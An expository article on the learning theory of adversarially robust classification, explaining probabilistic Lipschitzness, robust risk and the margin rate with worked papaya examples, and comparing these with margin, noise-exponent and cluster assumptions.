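# Probabilistic Lipschitzness as an assumption for adversarially robust learning

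## What must a learner guarantee when an adversary can move each test point?

Adversarially robust learning theory studies classifiers whose inputs someone may tamper with. Its main motivation came from image classification, where researchers found around 2013 that highly accurate neural networks can change their answer when an image changes by an amount no human viewer would notice. Theorists want to know how much training data a learner needs to resist such changes, but for some distributions no amount is enough, because no classifier can resist them. Whether one can depends on how close together points with different labels lie. Probabilistic Lipschitzness (PL) assumes that a randomly drawn point rarely lies near a point with a different label.

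### Learning without an adversary

The standard model of learning has no adversary. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces it with an example about papayas, simplified here to use softness but not colour. A newcomer to a Pacific island tastes some papayas from the market, notes how soft each one is, and wants a rule that predicts from softness whether the next papaya will be tasty. Each papaya is a point x, with a label y that is 1 if it is tasty and 0 if it is not. The tasted papayas and the future ones are drawn independently from the same probability distribution, which the learner does not know. A classifier h is any rule that assigns a label to every point, and its error is the probability that h(x) differs from y on a fresh papaya.

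A learner that considers every possible rule can memorise the papayas it has tasted and call all others "not tasty". This fits the sample perfectly but doesn't help predict which other papayas are tasty. The learner therefore chooses from a set of candidate rules fixed in advance, called a hypothesis class. For example, a class might contain the rule "tasty if softer than a" for each cut-off a. The problem is realizable if some rule in the class has zero error, as when the tasty papayas are exactly those above 0.5 on a softness scale from 0 to 1. In the agnostic case, there may be no such rule, for instance because two equally soft papayas can taste different, and the learner only has to come close to the error of the best rule in the class.

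The sample complexity of a class is the number of examples that suffices, whatever the distribution, for error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In the agnostic case, the error must instead be at most ε above that of the best rule in the class. This is the "probably approximately correct", or PAC, model of learning. For cut-offs in the realizable case, log(2/δ)/ε examples are enough. The proof uses two strips of papayas, one just above the true cut-off and one just below, each with probability ε. If the sample contains a papaya from each strip, then every cut-off that fits the sample lies between those two papayas and errs with probability at most ε. All m examples miss a given strip with probability (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm), which is at most δ/2 when m is at least log(2/δ)/ε, so the sample contains a papaya from each strip with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 106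 papayas are enough for the newcomer.

Learning a richer class takes more examples. The usual measure of richness is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Cut-offs have VC dimension 1, because a cut-off can give a single papaya either label, but no cut-off labels the firmer of two papayas tasty and the softer one not tasty. Intervals on the line have VC dimension 2, and axis-aligned rectangles in the plane have 4. The best learners need on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable case and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case.

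If the VC dimension is infinite, no sample size is enough for all distributions. The no-free-lunch theorem in *Understanding Machine Learning* proves this for the class of all labelling rules on an infinite set of points. For every learner and every sample size, there is a distribution on which some rule makes no errors, but the learner has error at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Even ordinary learning therefore needs some prior restriction, and the PAC model restricts the hypothesis class but not where the points lie.

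### The adversary and the robust risk

An adversary may replace each test point x with any point z within distance r of x, where r is the perturbation radius. The training examples are unchanged, and the test point keeps its original label. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, give the example of medical images labeled by whether they show a certain abnormality. A standard distance for images lets the adversary change every pixel value by at most r.

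The robust risk of a classifier h is the probability that the adversary can make it fail:

R(h) = the probability, over a random example (x, y), that some z within distance r of x has h(z) ≠ y.

When r = 0, this is the ordinary error. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, extended the realizable and agnostic definitions to this risk. Their realizable case requires some classifier in the class to have zero robust risk, which is a much stronger condition than zero ordinary error.

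A point x counts against h if h mislabels it or if h gives a different label to some point within r of x. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, call the first set of points the error region of h and the second its margin area. The robust risk is the probability that a point lands in at least one of them. To see why, suppose the adversary succeeds with some z, so that h(z) ≠ y. If h(x) ≠ y as well, x is in the error region. If h(x) = y, then h(x) and h(z) differ, so x is in the margin area. Conversely, a mislabelled point fails without being moved. And if x is in the margin area, h gives different labels to x and some reachable z; with only two possible labels, one of those answers must be wrong.

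The two sets can overlap, as the papaya example shows. Suppose softness is uniform between 0 and 1, the true cut-off is 0.5, and the learner's cut-off is 0.53. The learner's error region runs from 0.50 to 0.53, so its ordinary error is 0.03. Let a seller shift any softness reading by up to r = 0.02. The margin area then extends 0.02 on either side of the learner's cut-off, from 0.51 to 0.55. Together the two sets cover 0.50 to 0.55, so the robust risk is 0.05, less than the 0.07 obtained by adding their sizes.

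The margin area depends on h and on where the points fall, but not on their true labels. A learner can therefore hope to estimate its probability from unlabelled data, as Ashtiani and colleagues note.

Under this definition, even the rule that generates the labels can have positive robust risk. The true cut-off of 0.5 has no error region, but its margin area runs from 0.48 to 0.52, so its robust risk is 0.04. Some researchers prefer to compare h(z) with the true label of z, which removes this effect and changes the theory considerably, but the definition above is more common.

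### Two points that no amount of data can fix

A robust risk of 0.04 may be tolerable, but robust risk can be far higher. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) shows how much higher with a two-point distribution, though very similar constructions had appeared before. The points x₀ and x₁ are equally likely and lie less than r apart. x₀ always has label 0, and x₁ always has label 1.

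The accurate classifier labels both points correctly, so its ordinary error is 0. Its robust risk is 1 because the adversary can move either point onto the other. A constant classifier that answers 0 everywhere gives the same answer wherever the adversary moves a point. It is right on x₀ and wrong on x₁, so its robust risk is 1/2.

Every classifier errs with probability at least 1/2 against this adversary, because x₀ and x₁ each have probability 1/2 and the classifier must get at least one of them wrong. If it labels x₀ as 1, it misclassifies x₀. If it labels x₀ as 0, the adversary moves x₁ to x₀, and the classifier misclassifies x₁.

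Even a learner that knew the whole distribution in advance could not get its robust error below 1/2, so the difficulty is not the shortage of information that the no-free-lunch theorem describes. Ten draws show the learner both points with probability above 99.8%, and after that it has no more labels to discover. A simple hypothesis class does not help either. With the two points on a line, the problem is easy by the standards of ordinary learning, since the cut-offs have VC dimension 1 and include a rule with zero ordinary error.

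The two goals also conflict. A learner that converges to the lowest ordinary error ends up with robust risk 1, while one that converges to the lowest robust risk ends up mislabelling half the data. Chowdhury and Urner conclude that no learning method can converge to the optimum for both measures on this distribution.

The failure occurs because r is too large for the gap between the labels. For a classifier to have zero robust risk, differently labelled points must be at least 2r apart. Otherwise the adversary could move two points with different labels to the same place between them, and a classifier can give that place only one label. Few people would want to assume such a clean gap for real data. But guaranteeing a small robust risk requires some assumption that ties labels to distance, and limiting the size of the hypothesis class doesn't provide one. PL ties labels to distance and is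 milder than a clean gap, because it lets some points lie close to the other label as long as they are improbable.

### Benchmark error and excess error

The robust risk of the learned classifier is the sum of two parts. The benchmark error, B, is the lowest robust risk that any classifier under consideration can reach. The excess error is the risk added because the learner saw only finitely many examples. Textbooks split ordinary error in the same way, into approximation error and estimation error.

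In the papaya market with the meddling seller, the benchmark error among cut-offs is 0.04. The learner with its cut-off at 0.53 had robust risk 0.05, so its excess is 0.01. More tasting will remove this excess, which is exactly zero once the learner's cut-off is within 0.02 of the true one. The robust risk then stays at 0.04. In the two-point example, B is 1/2 and the excess falls to zero after a few draws.

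In 2019, Montasser and colleagues found a class of VC dimension 1 that cannot be robustly learned by any learner that must output a rule from the class. This includes the learner that picks the rule with the fewest robust mistakes on the training set. For any sample size, such a learner fails on some distribution, even when a rule with zero robust risk exists. They also showed that a learner free to combine several rules can succeed whenever the VC dimension d is finite, though their bound on the number of examples could be exponential in d.

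Two results from 2026 removed that exponential. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, trained the obvious learner on many random resamples of the data, let the resulting rules vote, and proved that in the realizable case a number of examples linear in d is enough. Hanneke and Shaeiri, working independently and with a different resampling scheme, covered the agnostic case at the optimal rate too. Their learner sees m examples and, with probability at least 1 − δ, has robust risk at most

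B + C · ( √( B · (d + log(1/δ)) / m ) + (d + log(1/δ)) / m ),

where C is a fixed constant. Up to such constants, ordinary learning has the same worst-case rates, for every radius and indeed for every way of specifying what the adversary may do. In the worst case over distributions, then, robustness costs no extra data.

This theorem is strong, but it does not limit the size of the benchmark B. For the two-point distribution, it guarantees only a robust risk of about 1/2. If labels and distances are badly matched, B will be too high to be useful, even though the learner competes with it efficiently.

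The bound on the excess requires a finite VC dimension, so it does not cover a learner whose candidate rules are too rich for that, such as one that copies the label of the nearest training example. The bound also describes the worst distribution, and the comparison with ordinary learning can differ on a particular one. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Schmidt and others on a family of distributions, each a mixture of two spherical Gaussians. For these distributions, a constant number of examples is enough for ordinary accuracy, while robust accuracy takes a number that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of input coordinates.

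PL restricts the distribution, so it could affect both parts of the risk. If few points lie near a differently labelled one, the adversary should have less to exploit and B should be small, at least when r is small compared with the distances at which PL gives a useful bound. If neighbours mostly share a label, each training example also gives information about the labels of nearby points, which might reduce the excess for the learners for which VC theory gives no guarantee.

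## What exactly does probabilistic Lipschitzness say?

A function f is Lipschitz if its value never changes faster than some fixed rate L. For any two points x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖,

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. The temperature along a road might satisfy this with L equal to half a degree per kilometre. Labels are more awkward because they jump from 0 to 1. If x and y have different labels, the left side is 1, so the points must be at least 1/L apart. A Lipschitz labelling therefore needs a gap of at least 1/L between the classes. If the points fill a connected region, such as all softness values from 0 to 1, there is no room for a gap and every papaya must have the same label.

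PL relaxes this condition by letting some points break it. At each distance, a function φ limits how much probability those points may have.

### The definition and its history

Urner, Ben-David and Shalev-Shwartz (2011), in *Access to Unlabeled Data can Speed up Prediction Time*, introduced the name and the first formula. They assumed deterministic labels, given by a labelling function f, and required for every λ > 0 that

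Pr over x [ some y has f(y) ≠ f(x) and ‖x − y‖ ≤ λ ] ≤ φ(λ).

Here x is a random data point and φ is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1. The paper sometimes also uses λ for the Lipschitz constant, which is an inverse distance, but reading λ as a distance everywhere is simplest. An ordinary Lipschitz labelling with constant L then has φ(λ) = 0 for every λ below 1/L.

The authors wanted to train a fast classifier, such as a linear one, from few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Their method first labels the unlabelled examples with a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest labelled example, and then trains the fast classifier on the result. The first step works only if close points usually share a label, so they needed a way to measure how far this is true. Steinwart and Scovel had proposed a very similar quantity in 2007 to analyse support vector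 machines.

The 2011 formula has a technical weakness. Suppose someone flips the label of every softness value that is a rational number. If softness has a continuous distribution, a papaya has probability zero of landing on such a value, so the data look exactly as before. But there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every point, so the probability in the formula jumps to 1. Urner (2013), in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, a doctoral thesis, removed the problem by counting only neighbours that have positive probability. For deterministic labels, this version requires that

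Pr over x [ Pr over y ( f(y) ≠ f(x) and ‖x − y‖ < λ ) > 0 ] ≤ φ(λ).

PL can be stated equivalently in terms of class regions. The region of label 1 is the set of places z such that every ball around z has a positive probability of containing a point with label 1. The region of label 0 is defined the same way. PL bounds the probability that a random point lies closer than λ to the region of the other label. The 2011 version uses "at most λ" instead of the 2013 version's "closer than λ", but this matters only if a positive fraction of the points lie at exactly distance λ.

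Every distribution satisfies PL for some φ, because the trivial choice φ(λ) = 1 always works. The assumption restricts the distribution only when φ is specified, and a smaller φ makes it stronger. From here on, φ means the smallest function that works for a given distribution, so φ(λ) equals the probability in the 2013 formula.

Urner's thesis applied PL to three kinds of learning in which labels are scarce: the semi-supervised setting of the 2011 paper; domain adaptation, where the labelled examples come from a different distribution than the test points; and active learning, where the learner starts with unlabelled points and chooses which ones to have labelled. In *PLAL*, Urner, Wulff and Ben-David (2013) gave a procedure for active learning that queries the labels of some points in a sample and fills in the rest. They proved that, under PL, running it before several common learning methods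 reduces the number of labels needed. As described in the thesis, the procedure works on a hierarchical clustering of the sample. If φ is small, most small clusters carry a single label, and a few queries in each will usually reveal it.

Later authors often cite only the papers from 2013 onwards. For example, *Efficient Agnostic Learning with Average Smoothness* (2023) lists PL among the measures of smoothness that statisticians have studied and credits it to three papers: Urner and Ben-David (2013), the active-learning paper, and a 2015 sequel.

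PL in Urner's sense is a property of the data, but other researchers use the same name, or nearly the same one, for a property of a trained model. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) applies it to the function that a model computes. Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues call a neural network probabilistically robust if its outputs on a random pair of inputs are likely to satisfy a Lipschitz condition. A model can have such a property whatever the data look like. For instance, a model that gives every input the same output is perfectly Lipschitz, even if it is wrong half the time.

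### What φ looks like in simple cases

Suppose softness is uniform on [0, 1] and papayas above 1/2 are tasty. A papaya has a differently labelled neighbour less than λ away exactly when its softness is between 1/2 − λ and 1/2 + λ. This interval has length 2λ, so φ(λ) = 2λ for λ up to 1/2. There is no gap between the classes, so the labelling function is not Lipschitz for any constant, but only 2% of papayas have a differently labelled neighbour within 0.01.

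φ depends on where the points fall as well as on their labels. If the cut-off stays at 1/2 but papayas of middling softness are rare, with density 4|x − 1/2|, then φ(λ) = 4λ², which is 0.0004 at λ = 0.01. If the density near the cut-off falls off as fast as e^(−1/|x − 1/2|), then φ(λ) is at most a constant times e^(−1/λ). Urner and colleagues gave an example of this kind in 2011 to show that differently labelled points can come arbitrarily close together and still be extremely rare.

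A curved boundary also gives a linear φ, at least for small λ. Suppose points are spread uniformly over the unit square, with label 1 inside a central disc of radius 1/4 and label 0 outside. The points within λ of the circle form a ring of area πλ, so φ(λ) = πλ for λ up to 1/4. Urner's thesis bounds φ for a ball in d dimensions by a constant times λ^d, but this exponent seems to be a mistake, because the shell around a ball's surface has a volume proportional to λ for small λ in any dimension.

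In high dimensions the constant can matter more than the exponent. Let x be uniform on the 100-dimensional unit cube, and let its label be 1 if an odd number of its coordinates exceed 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Moving a single coordinate across 1/2 flips the label. A point therefore has a differently labelled neighbour within 0.01 if any of its 100 coordinates lies within 0.01 of 1/2. Each coordinate avoids that strip with probability 0.98, so

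φ(0.01) = 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

The answer is the same whether distance means the largest change in any coordinate or the ordinary Euclidean distance, because the two are equal when only one coordinate changes. A distance of 0.01 is tiny in this cube, where two random points are typically about 4 apart in Euclidean distance. For small λ, φ(λ) is close to 200λ, so φ is linear near zero, as it is for the single cut-off. But φ(λ) falls to 0.01 only when λ is about 0.00005, compared with 0.005 for the single cut-off, where the label depends on one coordinate. A theorem that assumes φ(λ) ≤ Cλ therefore guarantees little unless C is known.

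### The worst neighbour and the random neighbour

Before stating the formula in the 2011 paper, Urner and colleagues describe PL more loosely, as how likely two points a given distance apart are to have different labels. This suggests a different quantity, the probability that two random points x and y are within λ of each other and have different labels. This probability can be far smaller than φ(λ), but it is never larger, because if y is close to x and has a different label, then x is one of the points counted in φ(λ) (ignoring events of probability zero and ties at exactly λ).

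To see how much smaller, take a thousand copies of the two-point example and place them far apart. All 2,000 points are equally likely, and each has a partner with the opposite label less than r away. Two random points are partners with probability 1/2,000, so the random-pair quantity at λ = r is only 0.0005. Yet the adversary can move any point onto its partner. As in the original example, every classifier has robust risk at least 1/2, and φ(r) = 1.

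Conditioning on the two points being close does not fix the random-pair version. In the thousand-copy example, the probability that two close points have different labels is 1/2, which does reveal the problem, but a different distribution can hide it again. Suppose a million such pairs have 99% of the probability, and the other 1% is in a tight cluster of points that all have label 0. Two random points that are close to each other then come from the cluster about 99% of the time, so their labels almost always agree. Every classifier still has robust risk of at least 0.495.

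These versions fail because they average over the second point, while the adversary chooses it. The robust risk is the probability that a random point x has at least one bad z within distance r. PL likewise considers a random x and the worst nearby y. An average over neighbours might have been good enough for nearest-neighbour learning without an adversary. In *Niceness assumptions for Learning Algorithms*, Kushagra proposed a different definition of PL, gave sample bounds for nearest-neighbour learning under it, and showed that neither definition implies the other, so a guarantee proved under one may not hold under the other.

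A small φ favours robustness, but φ can also be large when a classifier with low robust risk exists, because it depends on each point's worst neighbour, however rare that neighbour is. Suppose 99% of papayas are tasty, with softness uniform on [0, 1], and the other 1% are bad and occur only at the hundred values 0.005, 0.015, ..., 0.995. Every papaya is then within 0.006 of a differently labelled one, so φ(0.006) = 1. But a classifier that calls every papaya tasty has a robust risk of only 0.01, whatever the radius. Urner's thesis suggests a weaker measure that would consider how mixed each neighbourhood is, and leaves open whether the same results hold under it.

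### The canonical classifier and the margin rate

PL compares data points only with other data points. The adversary can also move x to a place where no data fall, and the classifier must give a label there too. Accuracy does not determine what that label should be. Suppose that papayas come in two equally common kinds, firm ones with softness uniform on [0, 0.3] and soft ones with softness uniform on [0.7, 1], and that only the soft ones are tasty. Any cut-off between 0.3 and 0.7 has zero error. But if r = 0.1, a cut-off at 0.31 has robust risk 0.15, because the adversary can push papayas between 0.21 and 0.3 across it. A cut-off at 0.5 has robust risk zero.

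Chowdhury and Urner single out one accuracy-optimal classifier, which they call the canonical classifier. It gives the more likely label where data fall and the label of the closer class region everywhere else, with ties broken either way. In the example, it switches labels at 0.5. They define the margin rate Φ(r) as the probability that a random point lies in this classifier's margin area, meaning that the classifier's label changes somewhere within r of the point. When labels are deterministic, the canonical classifier makes no errors on unperturbed data, so Φ(r) is exactly its robust risk.

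For the uniform papayas with a cut-off at 1/2, the canonical classifier is the cut-off itself and Φ(r) = 2r for r up to 1/2. So Φ(0.02) = 0.04, which is the robust risk given earlier for the true cut-off.

The authors remark that the margin rate is related to PL without saying exactly how. For deterministic labels, the triangle inequality gives a precise relation, which does not appear in their paper:

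φ(r) ≤ Φ(r) ≤ φ(2r).

In the derivation, "within r" means "closer than r", and we ignore events of probability zero. Let x be a random point with label 0; the argument for label 1 is the same.

For the first inequality, suppose x is one of the points counted in φ(r). Then the points with label 1 that lie closer than r to x have positive probability. The canonical classifier labels those points correctly, so its label changes within distance r of x, and x is in its margin area.

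For the second, suppose x is in the region of label 0 and in the margin area, so the canonical classifier gives label 1 to some point z less than r from x. Then z is at least as close to the region of label 1 as to the region of label 0. Since x is less than r from z, some point y in the region of label 1 is also less than r from z. By the triangle inequality, x is less than 2r from y, so x counts toward φ(2r).

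For the firm and soft papayas with r = 0.3, all three quantities differ. Papayas with different labels are at least 0.4 apart, so φ(0.3) = 0. But the adversary can move firm papayas with softness above 0.2, and soft papayas with softness below 0.8, past the cut-off at 0.5. These papayas make up a third of the total, so Φ(0.3) = 1/3. Firm papayas above 0.1 and soft papayas below 0.9 have a differently labelled papaya closer than 0.6, so φ(0.6) = 2/3.

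Neither inequality can be improved in general. If the data fill the whole space in which the adversary can move, there are no empty places to exploit and Φ(r) = φ(r). If the data are instead two equally likely points with different labels at distance 1, the canonical classifier switches labels halfway between them. Then Φ(r) jumps from 0 to 1 as r passes 1/2, while φ(λ) jumps as λ passes 1, so Φ(r) = φ(2r). Someone who knows φ but not how the data fill the space must therefore evaluate φ at twice the adversary's radius.

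### What changes when labels are noisy

Two equally soft papayas may taste different. Let p(x) be the probability that a papaya with softness x is tasty. If p(x) is strictly between 0 and 1 everywhere, every papaya has potential neighbours with the other label at distance zero, and counting differently labelled neighbours becomes useless. Urner's general definition counts steep changes in p instead. A point x contributes to φ(λ) if, with positive probability, a second random point y satisfies

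|p(x) − p(y)| > ‖x − y‖ / λ.

For deterministic labels, the left side is 0 or 1 and the condition reduces to the earlier one. In general, a change in p of size c counts only if it happens over a distance shorter than c · λ. For example, a change of 0.1 counts only if it happens over a distance shorter than 0.1 · λ.

Under this definition, φ no longer bounds Φ from either side. Let softness be uniform on [0, 1] and let p(x) = x, so that softer papayas are more likely to be tasty. The slope of p is 1 everywhere, so φ(λ) = 0 for all λ up to 1. But the canonical classifier still switches from "not tasty" to "tasty" at 1/2, so Φ(r) = 2r, as in the case without noise. Now suppose instead that p jumps from 0.6 to 0.9 at x = 1/2. "Tasty" is then the more likely label everywhere, so the canonical classifier never switches and Φ(r) = 0, but the jump of 0.3 gives φ(λ) = 0.6λ for small λ.

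Neither φ nor Φ measures label noise. If every papaya is tasty with probability 0.51 regardless of softness, φ and Φ are both zero at every distance, yet no classifier has error below 0.49. With noisy labels, a bound on the robust risk needs a separate term for the errors that even the most accurate classifier makes. *Hierarchical Label Queries with Data-Dependent Partitions* (2015), the sequel on active learning, introduced a new way of describing the distribution to handle labels with low noise.

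## How does it compare with margin and cluster assumptions?

Many other conditions also make learning easier. Several are called "margin" conditions, although they restrict quite different things. Some conditions concern only the labels, while others concern only where the inputs fall, such as the log-Lipschitz condition, which keeps the density of the data from changing too fast between nearby points. For robustness, the useful comparison is how large the benchmark error B, taken over all possible classifiers, can be at radius r under each condition. This section assumes deterministic labels except where it discusses noise.

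### Hard margins

The strictest condition is r-separation, which requires points from different classes to be at least 2r apart (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*). This is the case of PL where φ(λ) = 0 for every λ up to 2r. Since Φ(r) ≤ φ(2r), the canonical classifier then has zero robust risk.

Yang and colleagues prove directly that such a classifier exists, for any number of classes. With two classes, their proof uses the function

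f(x) = (distance from x to class 0 − distance from x to class 1) / 2r

and labels x by the sign of f. Moving x by less than r changes each distance by less than r, so f changes by less than 1. At a data point of class 1, the distance to class 1 is zero and the distance to class 0 is at least 2r, so f(x) is at least 1. The adversary can't bring it down to zero. At a data point of class 0, f(x) is at most −1 and the same argument applies. The resulting classifier picks the nearer class, so it is the canonical classifier again.

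The definition of r-separation allows no exceptions. Suppose that all the data are r-separated except for two isolated points with different labels, which lie close together and have a total probability of one in a million. The distribution is no longer r-separated, but φ(2r) is only 0.000001. Such exceptions occur in real data. Yang and colleagues found wide gaps in four image datasets, but only after removing a few duplicate or very noisy images.

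In much of the literature on linear classifiers, a hard margin means something narrower. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, define the margin of linearly separable classes as the largest γ for which some flat boundary classifies all the data correctly and stays at Euclidean distance at least γ from every data point. Data with margin γ are γ-separated, because any straight path from one class to the other covers at least γ on each side of the boundary. The converse fails, since a disc of one class inside a ring of the other can have a wide gap around it, but no straight line separates the two.

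A linear margin of at least r (for Euclidean perturbations) restricts the shape of the boundary, but it gives zero benchmark error even if the learner may only use linear classifiers. The excess error can still be large. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied data for which some linear classifier has zero robust risk at radius r. For every learner and every sample size n, they found such a distribution in d dimensions on which the expected robust risk is at least a constant times d/n. On the same distributions, a standard algorithm has expected ordinary error of order 1/n, with no dependence on d. Robustness is harder here because the learner must place its boundary precisely, and only examples close to the margin show where it should go. If some linear classifier has zero robust risk even at the larger radius r + γ, a suitable algorithm reduces the robust risk to order D²/(γ²n), where D is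 the diameter of the data, and this bound does not involve d.

### The Tsybakov noise condition

The condition that statisticians often call the "margin condition" does not involve distance at all. It goes back to work by Mammen and Tsybakov in the 1990s and limits how often labels are close to a coin flip. As before, let p(x) be the probability that a papaya with softness x is tasty. The quantity |2p(x) − 1| is 1 when the label is certain and 0 when it is a coin flip. Steinwart and Scovel (2007), in *Fast rates for support vector machines using Gaussian kernels*, say that a distribution has Tsybakov noise exponent q if, for some constant C and all small enough t > 0,

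Pr over x [ |2p(x) − 1| ≤ t ] ≤ C · t^q.

If softness x is uniform on [0, 1] and p(x) = x, the probability on the left is exactly t, so q = 1. If p(x) never falls between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability is zero for every t below 0.2, so the condition holds with q = ∞. Deterministic labels also give q = ∞.

The condition matters in ordinary learning because a learner needs many examples to find the more likely label when both labels are almost equally likely. It takes thousands of tastings, for instance, to tell whether papayas of a certain softness are tasty 51% or 49% of the time. When few papayas are like this, some learners can approach the lowest possible error faster than the usual 1/√n rate.

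The margin condition gives no protection against an adversary. The two-point example has deterministic labels, so it meets the condition in its strongest form, but B is still 1/2. Steinwart and Scovel point out that the formula does not specify where the noisy points are, so they prefer the name "noise condition".

PL doesn't imply the Tsybakov condition either. If every papaya is tasty with probability 1/2, then p is constant and φ is zero at every distance. But |2p(x) − 1| is zero everywhere, so the probability in the Tsybakov condition is 1 for every t, and the condition holds only with q = 0, which makes it vacuous. With deterministic labels, the Tsybakov condition always holds, so the comparison is trivial.

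### The geometric noise exponent

Steinwart and Scovel wanted a condition that does involve distance, and the one they proposed is the closest relative of PL. Let τ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest place where the other label is at least as likely, so that τ(x) is roughly the distance to the decision boundary. A distribution in d dimensions has geometric noise exponent α if there is a constant C such that, for all t > 0,

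E over x [ |2p(x) − 1| · exp(−τ(x)²/t) ] ≤ C · t^(αd/2),

where E means the average over random data points. The exponential factor is 1 on the boundary, about 0.37 at distance √t from it, and about 0.0001 at distance 3√t. The left side is therefore roughly the probability that a point lies within √t of the boundary, except that points with noisy labels count for less.

When labels are deterministic, |2p(x) − 1| is always 1 and the condition reduces to PL with a power function. To see this, set t = λ². Every point with τ(x) < λ then contributes at least 1/e to the average, so the probability of such points is at most e · C · λ^(αd). All the points counted in φ(λ) are among them, which gives

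φ(λ) ≤ e · C · λ^(αd).

Conversely, suppose φ(λ) is at most a constant times λ^(αd), and use the canonical classifier to define the more likely label where there is no data. Then the probability that τ(x) < λ is at most Φ(λ), which is at most φ(2λ). Adding up the contributions from each distance recovers the Steinwart-Scovel condition with a different constant. This equivalence does not appear in Steinwart and Scovel's paper, which predates PL.

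The factor d in the exponent can be confusing. For the uniform papayas with a cut-off at 1/2, φ(λ) = 2λ and d = 1, so α = 1. For the disc in the unit square, φ is also linear but d = 2, so α = 1/2. For the 100-dimensional cube in which any single coordinate can flip the label, α = 1/100. The exponent αd is 1 in all three cases, even though the constant in φ is about a hundred times larger for the cube than for the single cut-off.

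Steinwart and Scovel note that the exponent can be infinite even when the two classes touch, as long as the data thin out fast enough near the boundary. The earlier density that falls off as e^(−1/|x − 1/2|) is an example, because e^(−1/λ) shrinks faster than any power of λ.

They wanted to analyse support vector machines with Gaussian kernels, which build a classifier out of smooth bumps of some width w. Such a classifier has trouble following labels that change over distances much shorter than w. One term in their bound on the resulting error is proportional to w^(αd). When labels are deterministic, this term is the bound on φ evaluated at w.

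With noisy labels, the exponent can be misleading about robustness. For example, if p(x) = x and softness is uniform, labels near the cut-off at 1/2 are almost coin flips, so the condition gives the papayas there very little weight. The average on its left side is at most 2t, which gives α = 2, a better exponent than in the noise-free case. For t = 0.02², the average is 0.0008, but an adversary with r = 0.02 raises the error of the canonical classifier from 0.25 to 0.2704, an increase about 25 times as large as that average. The low weight reflects how little the choice of label near the cut-off matters without an adversary, but an adversary also makes the classifier wrong on the roughly half of these cases that it would have got right.

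### The cluster assumption

Urner and colleagues call PL "a notion of clusterability" in the abstract of their active-learning paper, which suggests a link to the cluster assumption of semi-supervised learning. Seeger's early version of that assumption was that two points should share a label if some path between them stays in regions where data are relatively dense.

Rigollet's *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption* (2007) made this precise. For a chosen density level ℓ > 0, Γ is the set of points where the data density is at least ℓ, and the connected pieces of Γ are the clusters. The assumption is that within each cluster, the same label is more likely at every point. It doesn't restrict labels outside Γ. Lowering ℓ enlarges Γ and can merge clusters, which makes the assumption stronger.

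This lets a learner that knows the clusters do well with few labelled examples, because it can take a majority vote of the labelled examples in each cluster. Rigollet proved that the excess ordinary error on Γ is then at most 2 · exp(−nδ²/2) after n labelled examples, where δ is small if some cluster is rare or has very noisy labels. The learner uses unlabelled data to find the clusters. For that step, Rigollet also assumes that the clusters are separated by some positive distance, however small.

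Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, describe the clusters differently. They treat the density as a mixture of finitely many components, each on its own connected region, and assume that the function to be learned is smooth on every set formed by overlaps of these regions. Their margin γ is the smallest width of such a set or the smallest gap between components. (The published formula used the largest distance between two region boundaries where the smallest was needed, as Singh, Nowak and Zhu, in *Errata for NIPS 2008 paper "Unlabeled data*, acknowledge.)

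γ counts as negative when components overlap. For instance, one component might cover softness from 0 to 0.6 and another from 0.4 to 1. The density is then higher between 0.4 and 0.6, and the label may change at both edges of that range even though there is no gap. A learner can find the edges from unlabelled data because the density jumps there.

Neither PL nor Rigollet's cluster assumption implies the other. Two examples show this.

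In the first example, softness is uniform on [0, 1] with a cut-off at 1/2. The density is 1 everywhere, so for any level ℓ up to 1 the whole interval is a single cluster containing both labels, and the cluster assumption fails. For ℓ above 1 there are no clusters, so the assumption holds trivially. Probabilistic Lipschitzness still holds with φ(λ) = 2λ, and the canonical classifier has a robust risk of only 2r.

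In an example for the other direction, [0, 1] is made up of a hundred clusters of equal length with gaps of 0.001 between them, and the labels alternate from one cluster to the next. The 99 gaps take up 0.099, so each cluster is 0.00901 long. If the data are uniform over the clusters, the density is about 1.11 inside them and zero in the gaps. The cluster assumption holds for every ℓ up to that density, and the margin, as Singh and colleagues define it, is 0.001. Yet every point is within 0.01 of a cluster with the other label, except those within 0.00001 of the two ends of [0, 1], so φ(0.01) is above 0.9999.

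At r = 0.01, every classifier has a robust risk of at least 1/2 on this distribution, which is no better than guessing. To see this, we can pair the first cluster with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. Shifting a point in the first cluster of a pair by 0.01001 gives a matching point in the second, with the opposite label. The adversary can move both points to their midpoint, so every classifier fails on at least one of the two. If r is below 0.0005, the adversary can't reach halfway across a gap, and the canonical classifier has zero robust risk.

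The cluster assumption thus depends on whether dense regions are separate but not on how far apart they are. A guarantee against an adversary also requires differently labelled clusters to be at least 2r apart. A classifier that picks the label of the nearest cluster then never fails on a point inside a cluster, and B is at most the probability that a point lies outside Γ. Some versions of the assumption already include a minimum distance. *Generalization Bounds For Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Learning With Autoencoders* (2019) simplifies the condition of Singh and colleagues to require clusters at least η apart. If each cluster also has a single label, this is a hard margin, and B is zero for r up to η/2.

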